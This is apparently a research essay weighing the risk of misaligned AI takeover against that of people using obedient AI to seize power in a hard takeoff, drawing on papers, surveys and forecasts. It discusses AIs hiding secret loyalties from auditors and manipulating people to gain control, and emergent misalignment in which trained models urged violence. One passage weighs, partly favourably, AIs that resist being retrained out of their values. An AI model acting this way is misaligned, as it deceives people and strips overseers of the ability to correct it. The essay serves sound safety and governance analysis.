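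Now suppose the attempt would work only half the time, and failing would be as bad as living under the rival. Trying to seize power is then worth 3, and *p* has to be above 70%. Making a seizure harder therefore lowers *g* both by making an attempt less likely to succeed and by making it less tempting. But the rival can do the same calculation, and each may become more willing to act as they grow more suspicious of the other. 80,000 Hours warns that even efforts to prevent power grabs could start a scramble for power, by convincing people that everyone else is planning a power grab.

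### What a successful takeover requires

The AI Futures Project's scenario rests on four assumptions.

- Developers solve alignment in time, so the most advanced AIs have the goals that their developers intended.
- Checking an AI's goals remains harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot in progress.
- A single company in a single country has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

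The paper says the alignment assumption might well be false, and admits that it is in tension with the assumption that nobody can check an AI's goals. If nobody can check them, it is hard to see how developers could be confident that they had given the AI the right ones. Both assumptions could still hold if training worked better than the tests for it, but then the usurper would also be relying on an AI whose loyalty nobody could confirm.

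Even a hard takeoff doesn't guarantee a commanding lead, since two companies could take off within days of each other. The authors leave readers to judge how plausible a power-hungry company head is, but their own guesses at the chance that a company head becomes dictator, if no AI takes over first, range from 2% to 20%.

In the scenario, the head secures the AI's loyalty in August 2027, within weeks of first considering the idea. Political control takes much longer. Later that year the government sets up a committee to oversee the company, and in late 2028 an ally of the head wins the presidential election. The head eventually makes the real decisions while a president holds the title, and there is never an open coup. Congress, the courts and the voters have more than a year to intervene, but they don't know they need to, and many of them increasingly get their advice from the AI.

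### Is this easier to prevent than misalignment?

The AI Futures Project thinks a suitably worried government could stop company heads and other insiders from making AIs personally loyal to them, and that this would be "considerably easier" than preventing misalignment. It recommends requiring companies to disclose what they are doing, setting up tamper-proof oversight of every employee, and designing the security system so that no one person or AI understands all of it.

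There is a good reason to agree with them. An AI can become misaligned even if everyone who built it behaved well, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. A secret loyalty requires someone to break the rules, and institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest insiders. Just as a bank can require two people to open a vault, an AI company can require several people to approve changes to a model. *AI-enabled coups* suggests giving different teams control of different stages of development, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that later tampering can be detected. These measures don't require understanding how an AI thinks, and the prospect of prison can also deter people from trying.

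However, a seizure of power that would be easy to prevent can still happen if nobody prevents it. A hard takeoff would leave little time to introduce new rules, so most of the protection would have to be in place beforehand. The people these rules are meant to restrain also have the most power to block or remove them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could get rid of many safeguards, but argue that some would be harder to remove. For example, a government can't change a company's terms of service on its own. They also expect AI developers who follow their report's advice to train models to refuse to help with a coup.

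Safeguards that stop a company head from seizing power may not stop a head of state. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. A president or prime minister who wanted to misuse the AI might control the agencies meant to prevent it. The AI Futures Project's optimism is therefore more convincing about company insiders than about *g* as a whole.

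### Would anyone stop it in time?

Sceptics expect existing institutions to do much to prevent a seizure of power. In 80,000 Hours' account of this view, voters, journalists, politicians and rival businesses all stand to lose if a few people take control, and they will try very hard to keep the power they have. Alexander mostly expected governments to stop a company that grew too powerful, because they have armies and laws.

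But they have to be able to tell what is going on. When *AI-enabled coups* came out in April 2025, companies had no obligation to tell the public how capable their internal models were. Even a government that knew about the AI might not recognize a plot. An executive who restricts access to a powerful model may be protecting it from spies or planning to use it alone, and the two look very similar from outside.

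Colleagues may know more, and the leaks to Axios about unreleased models suggest that a plot involving many employees would probably leak too. But a leak helps only if someone can act on it. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out. A board with evidence of a coup would surely get more support, but it would still have to defeat someone with a superintelligent adviser. Colleagues also become a weaker safeguard as AI takes over more of their work.

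Close rivals would be a better safeguard, because they could use their own AIs to examine and resist the leader's AI. The AI Futures Project agrees that a single group would find it harder to act against government and society if several companies remained close competitors. It also thinks a company head is less likely to take over if alignment proves so difficult that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, since officials would then be watching what happened inside the companies.

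A hard takeoff weakens this safeguard quickly. A rival three months behind might be able to find a secret loyalty in the leader's AI at the start of the takeoff, but have no chance a few weeks later. Rivals would therefore have to start inspecting before anyone was sure a takeoff was happening, when the leading company would have the strongest commercial reasons to refuse.

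## Can one failure cause, prevent or disguise the other?

Training an AI to be more obedient can also make it more useful to a usurper. A usurper who then puts the AI in charge of an army makes it easier for that AI to disobey.

### Does better alignment help the wrong people?

Misaligned AI may tend to take over, while aligned AI may tend to empower malicious people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine whether this leaves developers with a dilemma. They think that in practice many techniques reduce one risk but increase the other, though nothing in the concept of alignment makes this trade-off unavoidable.

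Aligning an AI to a target that includes everyone could in theory avoid both failures, but only as long as no one able to retrain the AI changes that target. With current methods, a small amount of further training can overwrite the behavior that earlier training instilled.

Developers could also give the AI only short-term goals, which would lower the risk of misaligned takeover without making the AI more obedient. This would probably protect less against a usurper, who could supply the long-term plan and give the AI one short task at a time.

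Partial alignment can prevent both failures or allow both, depending on what the AI is reliable at. In a hard takeoff, developers would have trouble aiming for the kind that prevents both, because an AI that changes every week may not stay at one degree of alignment for long.

Static alignment, in which the AI keeps its operators' original goals, protects against an operator who later decides to seize power, but the AI would also keep pursuing a goal that its operators realize was a mistake. A dynamically aligned AI would accept their correction, but it would also help its operators carry out a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current training produces. Training an AI to follow whatever instructions it receives looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed set of preferences looks more static.

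### Which techniques make misuse easier?

The most familiar alignment technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the AI to give answers that the second model scores highly. In a variant called *constitutional AI*, another AI gives the feedback. Developers usually use these methods to make an AI helpful, honest and harmless.

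Helpfulness and honesty make an AI more useful to people with bad aims, while harmlessness makes it less useful to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the three together plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Users keep finding ways around the harmlessness training, and an AI that had never learned to be helpful would be much less dangerous. The inventors of constitutional AI conceded that their method makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

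*Representation engineering* changes an AI more directly. Researchers find the patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something like honesty or power-seeking and strengthen or weaken them, which can make a model more or less honest. This requires access to the model's internals, so for now it mostly helps designers, people who steal the model, and anyone with open weights (trained parameters the developer has released publicly).

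Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about *robustness*, keeping an AI's behavior stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. Robustness would stop users from tricking the AI without giving anyone a new way to choose its goals. But a perfectly robust AI with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in *AI control*, methods for staying safe even if an AI is trying to subvert its operators.

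Much of this analysis concerns users, who matter less in a hard takeoff because they would be stuck with an older model. Designers can leave out the harmlessness training and make an AI robustly loyal to themselves. In their hands, an alignment technique that works raises *a*, the chance that the AI obeys, and so raises the chance of malicious control in proportion, unless something else lowers *g*, the chance that the designers use it to seize power.

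### Does a coup let the AI take over?

In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter suggested that a human takeover might also prevent an AI takeover, because it would end the competition that makes developers reckless. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, partly agreed. He thought the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, because there would be less competition within the country and because the coup would be evidence that the AIs were aligned. They would have been capable of seizing a country, but would have done so on someone's orders and then "handed the power right back to that person".

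Finnveden thought coups would prevent few AI takeovers, because a coup mostly succeeds when the AI is obedient, and an obedient AI is unlikely to take over anyway. Most successful coups would therefore happen where nobody would otherwise have seized power.

If the AI isn't obedient, an attempted coup makes matters worse, because the usurper has few people to keep the AI in check. Another participant in the discussion listed steps a usurper might take, such as training an AI to hide its loyalties from auditors or carrying out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it. A misaligned AI would want someone to take the same steps. It could also seek out greedy people and offer them power in return for more influence of its own. The participant called this strategy "divide and rule" and compared it to that of the Conquistadors.

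A made-up example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is obedient and a 20% chance that someone attempts a coup with it. Nobody can tell whether the AI is obedient, so an attempt is equally likely either way. If someone attempts a coup, an obedient AI always puts them in charge. A disobedient AI has a 50% chance of taking over if nobody attempts a coup and a 90% chance if somebody does.

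malicious control = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

misaligned takeover = 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.116

If nobody ever attempted a coup, the probability of misaligned takeover would also fall by about a seventh, to 0.10. This modest reduction would be larger if coup attempts were more common or if disobedient AIs rarely succeeded without a coup attempt.

The participant who listed the usurper's steps also pointed out that several precautions work against both dangers. Audits of an AI's goals can reveal a secret loyalty or an unintended goal. Security that stops an employee from tampering with a model also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its goals on to its successors.

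### Who is in charge after the coup?

A participant in the same discussion objected to treating a successful coup as good evidence of alignment. A misaligned AI that found people convenient for taking over the United States would have no obvious reason to stop using them the next day. It might keep the new ruler in place while it gathered more power. The participant thought a coup more strongly suggested misalignment, because a world that let one happen, although almost nobody wanted it and there were practical ways to prevent it, had probably neglected basic work on alignment too.

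In the example above, if a disobedient AI always pushed the usurper aside openly, seeing the usurper still in charge would prove that the AI was obedient. But if it always kept the usurper as a figurehead, outsiders would see an apparently successful coup 19.6% of the time, and the AI would be in control in about 18% of those cases. Seeing an apparently successful coup would then raise the chance that the AI was obedient only from 80% to 82%.

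Finnveden replied that this partly depends on what counts as an AI takeover. Suppose the ruler believes he is in charge, but the AIs are almost certain to end up in control and he is only useful to them for now in international politics. If this counts as an AI takeover, Finnveden's claim that a real human takeover makes a later AI takeover much less likely still holds. If it counts as a human takeover, the claim fails, because an AI takeover would often follow. He added that the practical effect is the same under either label.

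The label matters when comparing probabilities, because the same case could be counted under either risk. A ruler who is only a figurehead is a case of misaligned takeover, because the AI holds the decisive power. A reasonable test is whether the ruler could still stop the AI or change its course if they disagreed about something important. If so, a human is in control. Nobody may ever run this test, though, because a clever AI could avoid open disagreements by persuading the ruler to want what it wants. A forecaster who counts every apparent dictator as a case of malicious control will overestimate that risk and underestimate the risk of misaligned takeover.

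The confusion could also start before anyone takes power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a publicly deployed AI that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The behavior alone doesn't show whether someone planned it or it was an accident of training. An employee who had planted a loyalty could call it an accident, and colleagues might believe the employee if such accidents were common.

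### Emergent misalignment

A malicious operator may also accidentally make an AI misaligned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training an AI to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in many other ways, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

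*Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that the effect didn't appear in the controls, which were models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So flawed code alone didn't cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming someone who had asked for ordinary help.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested the models on 44 questions and found broad misalignment after training on each set of wrong answers, but not on the matching correct ones. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Mild misalignment appeared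 when a quarter of the health advice was bad, but with code, three-quarters had to be bad. They also cite another team's experiments, in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on thirteen kinds of bad data and measured eight kinds of misbehavior outside the subject of the training. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase in misbehavior. For example, a model that deceived people in 50% of test answers before training and 75% afterwards would score 0.5 for deception. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for the least susceptible model to 0.565 for the most susceptible. The lowest score may reflect the training method, which changed only some parts of that model's unusual network, and part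 of the highest score may come from lost ability.

Deception rose in all eight models after the extra training, though barely in the least susceptible one. Another model scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Deception was already common in these tests before the extra training, so the high scores don't show that the training made honest models deceptive. But they do suggest that a large change in the behavior that would matter most to a conspirator can occur alongside a low overall rate.

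### How fragile is the effect?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by the characters a model learns to imitate from its original training text. A villain would give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain in other conversations too. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

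Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the training data. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

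This disagreement bears on whether the usurper can control the AI. If harmful training makes the AI villainous in general, it may turn on the usurper. If the bad behavior instead spreads to similar tasks and weakens as tasks become less similar, the usurper might be able to contain it by choosing the training data carefully.

Other results suggest that this kind of misalignment may not be very hard to contain. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed harmful examples with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of 6,000 insecure examples with just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that similarly quick recoveries in its own experiments were largely due to differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push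 models back and forth between good and bad behavior. Surface features of the data clearly matter a lot, so no single rate describes AI in general.

### Would a malicious operator get an obedient AI?

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that emergent misalignment gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model "across the board". This would be much more useful to someone who wants chaos than to someone who wants to rule, because a ruler needs an AI that lies to other people but stays honest with the ruler.

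The experiments mostly don't test that combination. A model that gives its own user flawed code is betraying that user, whereas a usurper's AI would harm outsiders on its master's orders. The nearest comparison is a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. Wang and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of GPT-4o the same 44 questions before any training on bad advice. It scored 7% for misalignment because of problems in a few narrow areas, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. So training an AI to comply with harmful requests doesn't seem to turn it against everyone.

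The helpful-only model sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't asked about it. OpenAI hadn't known about this side effect, which Wang and colleagues think probably came from the helpful-only training. In a separate experiment, they rewarded versions of a reasoning model for wrong answers, and the helpful-only versions became substantially more misaligned than the ones with safety training. An operator who removes the safeguards may therefore get an AI that usually obeys but becomes misaligned more easily under later training.

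A secret loyalty is harder to train, since the AI has to deceive almost everyone it deals with. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, such AIs could cause catastrophic harm only if someone can train real loyalty into them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they see only what the model writes. This makes it unlikely that malicious training always backfires. But loyalty in a small model under test is weak evidence that a superintelligent model would stay loyal when it could manage without the person it serves.

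Emergent misalignment probably makes malicious operators somewhat less likely than careful ones to end up with an obedient AI, which shifts some probability from malicious control to misaligned takeover. But it is too easy to avoid or reverse to count as a safeguard. The effect would be largest for a usurper in a hurry, who trains an AI to deceive others and doesn't check whether it is also deceiving them. Even a usurper who understood the danger might go ahead, if they wanted to rule the world badly enough to accept a 90% chance of losing it to the AI for a 10% chance of success.

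### Should an AI refuse to help anyone seize power?

Developers could try to make an AI that is safe to trust with power but useless to a usurper. Anthropic attempts this in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, with a rule against helping to concentrate power illegitimately. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and to an employee who might refuse to break antitrust law. If AI replaces the people whose refusal used to stop coups, it could refuse in their place.

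An AI can refuse to join a coup only if it recognizes that it is being asked to join one. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't verify who is giving it instructions or why. Its constitution for Claude suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would do harm. This approach works fairly well for a request to make poison gas, but a coup is harder to spot because many of its steps, such as restricting access to a powerful model, look like ordinary management.

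A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that people might be unable to correct an AI that acts on its own values and won't let anyone overrule them, even if those values turned out to be terrible. The AI might even start by taking over, since many people would always disagree with its values and it couldn't enforce them any other way. The commenter concluded that people must be able to adjust an AI's goals, and that only an AI aligned with its operators' intentions allows this.

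Another commenter replied that developers already train AI to refuse to help build a bomb, and that refusing to help with a coup is a natural extension of this. But the commenter warned that as an AI becomes smarter and has to resist cleverer attempts to subvert it, the training gives it more and more values of its own, which eventually becomes unsafe unless developers get better at teaching good ones.

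The two sides are partly talking about different behavior. An AI can refuse to take part in something and still let people retrain it or shut it down, or it can fight to keep its values. Claude's role under the constitution is close to the first: it may act as a conscientious objector, but it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical aims. This answers much of the objection about terrible values, because people could still correct them.

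It also means a usurper could get around the refusal by retraining the AI. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if people can correct its goals, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can also repurpose such an AI for catastrophic ends. An AI that protected its own goals would be harder to misuse, but the same tendency is a standard reason to fear an AI takeover. The word "appropriate" might help if Claude could tell legitimate retraining from a usurper's, but then people might also need to correct Claude's judgment about legitimacy.

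The constitution raises the same problem. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced. That seems right, but a document that is easy to amend is also easy for the head of a company to weaken.

An AI that resists being retrained out of its refusal is worth the risk only if people are likely enough to abuse an obedient one. Suppose a fully obedient design has a 90% chance of working as intended, and a resistant one has an 85% chance because developers can't fix its mistakes. Suppose also that an AI that doesn't work as intended takes over 80% of the time, and that the resistant design cuts *g*, the chance that people with a working AI use it to seize power, by three-quarters. The resistant design then lowers the combined risk only if *g*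 for the fully obedient design is more than about 6%.

A less drastic measure is to stop making helpful-only models. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* asked why companies need them, and someone replied that they might not. For most internal work, companies could use models that still refuse the worst requests. They could remove the safeguards only for particular safety tests and delete those versions afterwards. A usurper could still retrain an ordinary model, perhaps quickly, but doing so might leave evidence for colleagues to find.

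## What probabilities have people given?

Most published estimates cover only misaligned AI takeover or only malicious human control, or combine both into a single probability of disaster, and few assume a hard takeoff. Readers can still use them to work out how low the probability of misaligned takeover would have to be for malicious control to be more likely.

### Estimates for one failure at a time

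The most direct estimate of malicious control comes from the AI Futures Project, which gives a 2% to 20% chance that a company head becomes dictator if no AI takes over first. Its members expect a higher figure if small groups are included. The estimate also leaves out presidents and other heads of state, whom they consider plausible usurpers, and it doesn't specify a time limit.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave one of the higher estimates for misaligned takeover in a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (existential risk), a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a reader asked how likely human extinction was in the next ten years, Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover in that period at "like 35%". This was a quick comment with no calculation behind it, but Shlegeris works on preventing AI takeover.

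Extinction is much less likely than takeover on this view. The reply mostly endorsed estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks an AI takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years about 25% of the time. Multiplying the 35% chance of takeover by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a similar figure of 10% for extinction within ten years without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Someone who gives 10% for extinction and accepts Greenblatt's 25% would put the chance of takeover at about 40%.

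Many well-known people have given their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers are of little use for comparing misaligned AI with malicious humans, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or loss of control over society, and people may cause it by using AI as a weapon. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess."

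EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* presents a model that predicts about 25% of the work AI does will end up "uncooperative" on the central path. This is a share of AI labor, not a 25% chance of takeover.

### The break-even point

Let *t* be the chance of an AI takeover, and *c* the chance of malicious control if no AI takes over. Then

malicious control = (1 − *t*) × *c*

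This is larger than *t* when

*t* < *c* / (1 + *c*)

If *c* is 2%, malicious control is the more likely failure only when the chance of AI takeover is below about 2%. If *c* is 20%, the break-even point is about 17%. (*c* differs slightly from the earlier *g*, because "no AI takeover" also covers disobedient AIs that never take over and futures where nobody builds superintelligent AI.)

| Chance of AI takeover (*t*) | Malicious control if *c* = 2% | Malicious control if *c* = 20% | *c* needed for a tie |
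|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 16% | 25% |
| 35% | 1.3% | 13% | 54% |

With Shlegeris's 35% chance of misaligned takeover, the chance of malicious control is between 1.3% and 13%, so misaligned takeover is about 3 to 27 times as likely. If adding heads of state and small groups doubled the AI Futures Project's highest guess to 40%, the chance of malicious control would rise to 26%, still less than 35%. But if the chance of misaligned takeover were 20%, that doubling would make malicious control more likely, at 32%.

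This calculation combines different people's answers to different questions. Shlegeris's 35% covers ten years, while the AI Futures Project's range has no time limit, which makes the two harder to compare. Shlegeris didn't give a figure for the longer run, but it would presumably be higher.

Combining answers also goes wrong when people disagree about how powerful AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly forecasters with good track records, gave 0.12%. If 0.12% is the chance of AI takeover and *c* is 2%, malicious control is about 17 times as likely as misaligned takeover. But a sceptic who doubts that anyone will build such powerful AI this century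 should also doubt that a company head will use it to rule the world, so that person's *c* could be far below 2%.

### Scott Alexander's estimates

Scott Alexander comes fairly close to giving probabilities for both outcomes in *My AI Opinions*, on his newer blog Astral Codex Ten. He is more hopeful about control than he was in 2015. Given how much effort companies now put into safety, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humanity can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies did only what ordinary business incentives encourage.

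If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned, they might obey a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered pandemic might come first. The overall chance of this is 80% × 30%, or 24%. He doesn't divide the 24% among these causes, but abhorrent regimes would have to account for more than five-sixths of it to be more likely than the AIs wanting humanity gone.

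He probably doesn't think they account for that much. He has tried to imagine a corporate coup in detail and "can't make it hang together", because the chief executive would need help from alignment researchers and security staff. He compares it to a hospital executive getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. A government coup worries him more, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and prevent it.

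The hospital comparison is weaker if AI can do most of the doctors' part. In the AI Futures Project's story, the company head claims to be investigating insider threats and asks a few submissive employees for access to some systems. Copies of the AI then do the technical work, so none of the employees has to know about the plot.

Alexander's figures also leave out many cases that count as malicious control here. He thinks things would probably go fine after most successful coups, since a secure dictator with plenty of everything would have little reason other than sadism to be brutal. His 24% excludes those coups, so he could think a successful coup is much more likely than an abhorrent regime. He still seems to consider misaligned AI the more likely failure, but his figures aren't enough to confirm that.

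He doesn't treat the 20% as precise either. He admits he may be too attached to the number, partly because it doesn't sound too high or too low.

Some people rank the two dangers the other way round. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one commenter gave a combined probability of about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, and about 10% to direct takeover by a scheming AI once developers had added safeguards. But the 40% includes cases where people lose influence gradually without anyone seizing power. If those cases make up most of it, the commenter's probability for malicious human control alone could be below 10%.

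### Surveys that asked about both

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 which scenarios would be most likely if AI did cause an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. In the "misuse" scenario, one or more people caused the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. This excluded some cases that involved war, which was a separate scenario. Other scenarios involved AI with unintended goals.

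The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. Clarke and colleagues advised treating the results with caution, partly because the scenarios could overlap. The misuse category also doesn't match malicious control exactly, since it includes someone who wants only destruction but leaves out a dictator whose rule isn't bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern several possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. About 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and a smaller share did so for a powerful AI whose goals were not set right. This suggests that researchers take human abuse of AI at least as seriously as misalignment, though respondents could be very concerned about authoritarian use because it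 is already happening. Existing dictators can use AI for surveillance without a decisive advantage over anyone abroad.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that did collect probabilities. In late 2025, 272 experts took part using the Delphi method, in which they gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and could then change their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. For "power centralization", the average was 18% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the averages were about 17% and 9%.

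Of the published surveys, this one comes closest to a direct comparison. It puts power centralization very slightly ahead, but the difference is too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from about 12% to 25%, and the two averages come from partly different groups of experts, because each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

The definitions are a bigger problem. "Power centralization" meant AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. This could happen without anyone seizing power. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of being catastrophic within five years, even with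 precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts also weren't assuming that somebody already had superintelligent AI.

### The survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of existential risk work, surveyed attendees before the event. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

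That question covers both failures, since a permanent human dictatorship could also disempower nearly everyone. Respondents also interpreted it in different ways. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, and a future under a dictator's AI might meet that condition for some humans. So the 25% can't be used as an estimate of the chance of AI takeover.

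The survey also asked where the community working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards less work on misaligned AI takeover (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2).

The respondents didn't necessarily think human takeover was more likely. Someone who gives AI takeover a 20% chance and human takeover a 5% chance could reasonably want the next ten researchers to work on human takeover if 1,000 people already work on AI takeover and only 20 on human takeover. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected, and another thought human takeover might be easier for politicians and the public to understand. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, one of the top concerns was AI companies gaining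 power over the governments meant to oversee them (CFR 2026), but experts can be very concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticized the sample in the comments. He argued that the organizers had invited people who largely shared one set of views, and that influential members of the group had promoted work on human takeover in memos on the event's reading list. Polling the attendees afterwards and presenting the results as what AI safety leaders think, he said, creates an echo chamber. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also found the resources question confusing, because people who assumed a fixed total had to mark some items down to mark others up, while people who didn't could ask for more of everything.

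An organizer replied that some talks and popular memos had emphasized human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. The organizer added that many had probably answered before reading them, and that many would have already thought about these questions. The organizers had highlighted some memos at the start, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks of aligned AI did well.

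The reply makes it less likely that the reading list produced the result, but it doesn't address the complaint about who was invited. Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle Kulveit described that at least claim to care about existential risk. They included academic machine learning researchers, Pause AI (which campaigns to stop AI development), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (known for its pessimism about alignment). An attendee thought about half of the five groups were decently represented. The survey gives a decent picture of what one influential part of the field wants to work on, but it's poor evidence about which failure is more likely.

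The slight lean against more work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work. This difference fits the view that developers with less time are less likely to solve alignment, although AGI can arrive soon without a hard takeoff if it then takes years to become vastly superhuman.

### Do any of these estimates assume a hard takeoff?

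In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts on how risk changes if AI improves quickly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by then. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. A catastrophe meant more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years.

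The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how much of this risk came from misaligned AI and how much from people misusing it. In a separate question about democracy, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies now among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

This 25% is not directly comparable to the 5% that the same experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Two more authoritarian governments would not give one person a decisive advantage over everyone else, and voters or soldiers could bring them about with little help from AI. The 5% excludes any AI takeover that kills less than a tenth of humanity. The forecasts suggest that experts expect rapid progress to make both mass death and authoritarian rule more likely, but they don't show which risk grows faster. The rapid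 scenario also describes how capable AI is by 2030, and AI could reach that level through several years of steady improvement rather than a hard takeoff.

Alexander's 20% for AIs that want to eliminate humanity comes partly from takeoffs much slower than a hard one, so the chance in a hard takeoff could be quite different. He gives only a 25% chance that it will take less than a year to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI takeover is 40% in that fast quarter of cases and about 13% in the rest, which averages to 20%. Suppose also that *c* is 20% at any speed.

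In the slower cases, malicious control would then have a 17% chance and be more likely than misaligned takeover. In the fast cases, it would have a 12% chance, against 40% for misaligned takeover. The overall chances would be fairly close, at 20% for misaligned takeover and 16% for malicious control. But in a hard takeoff, misaligned takeover would be much more likely, unless the speed also made people much more likely to seize power.

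## Does keeping AI in few hands raise or lower each risk?

People can change these odds by deciding who can have or build advanced AI. A government or company might restrict who can see the research, get the weights of finished models, or train new ones. Restrictions leave fewer careless developers who could lose control of an AI, but also fewer people able to resist whoever controls one.

### What openness does

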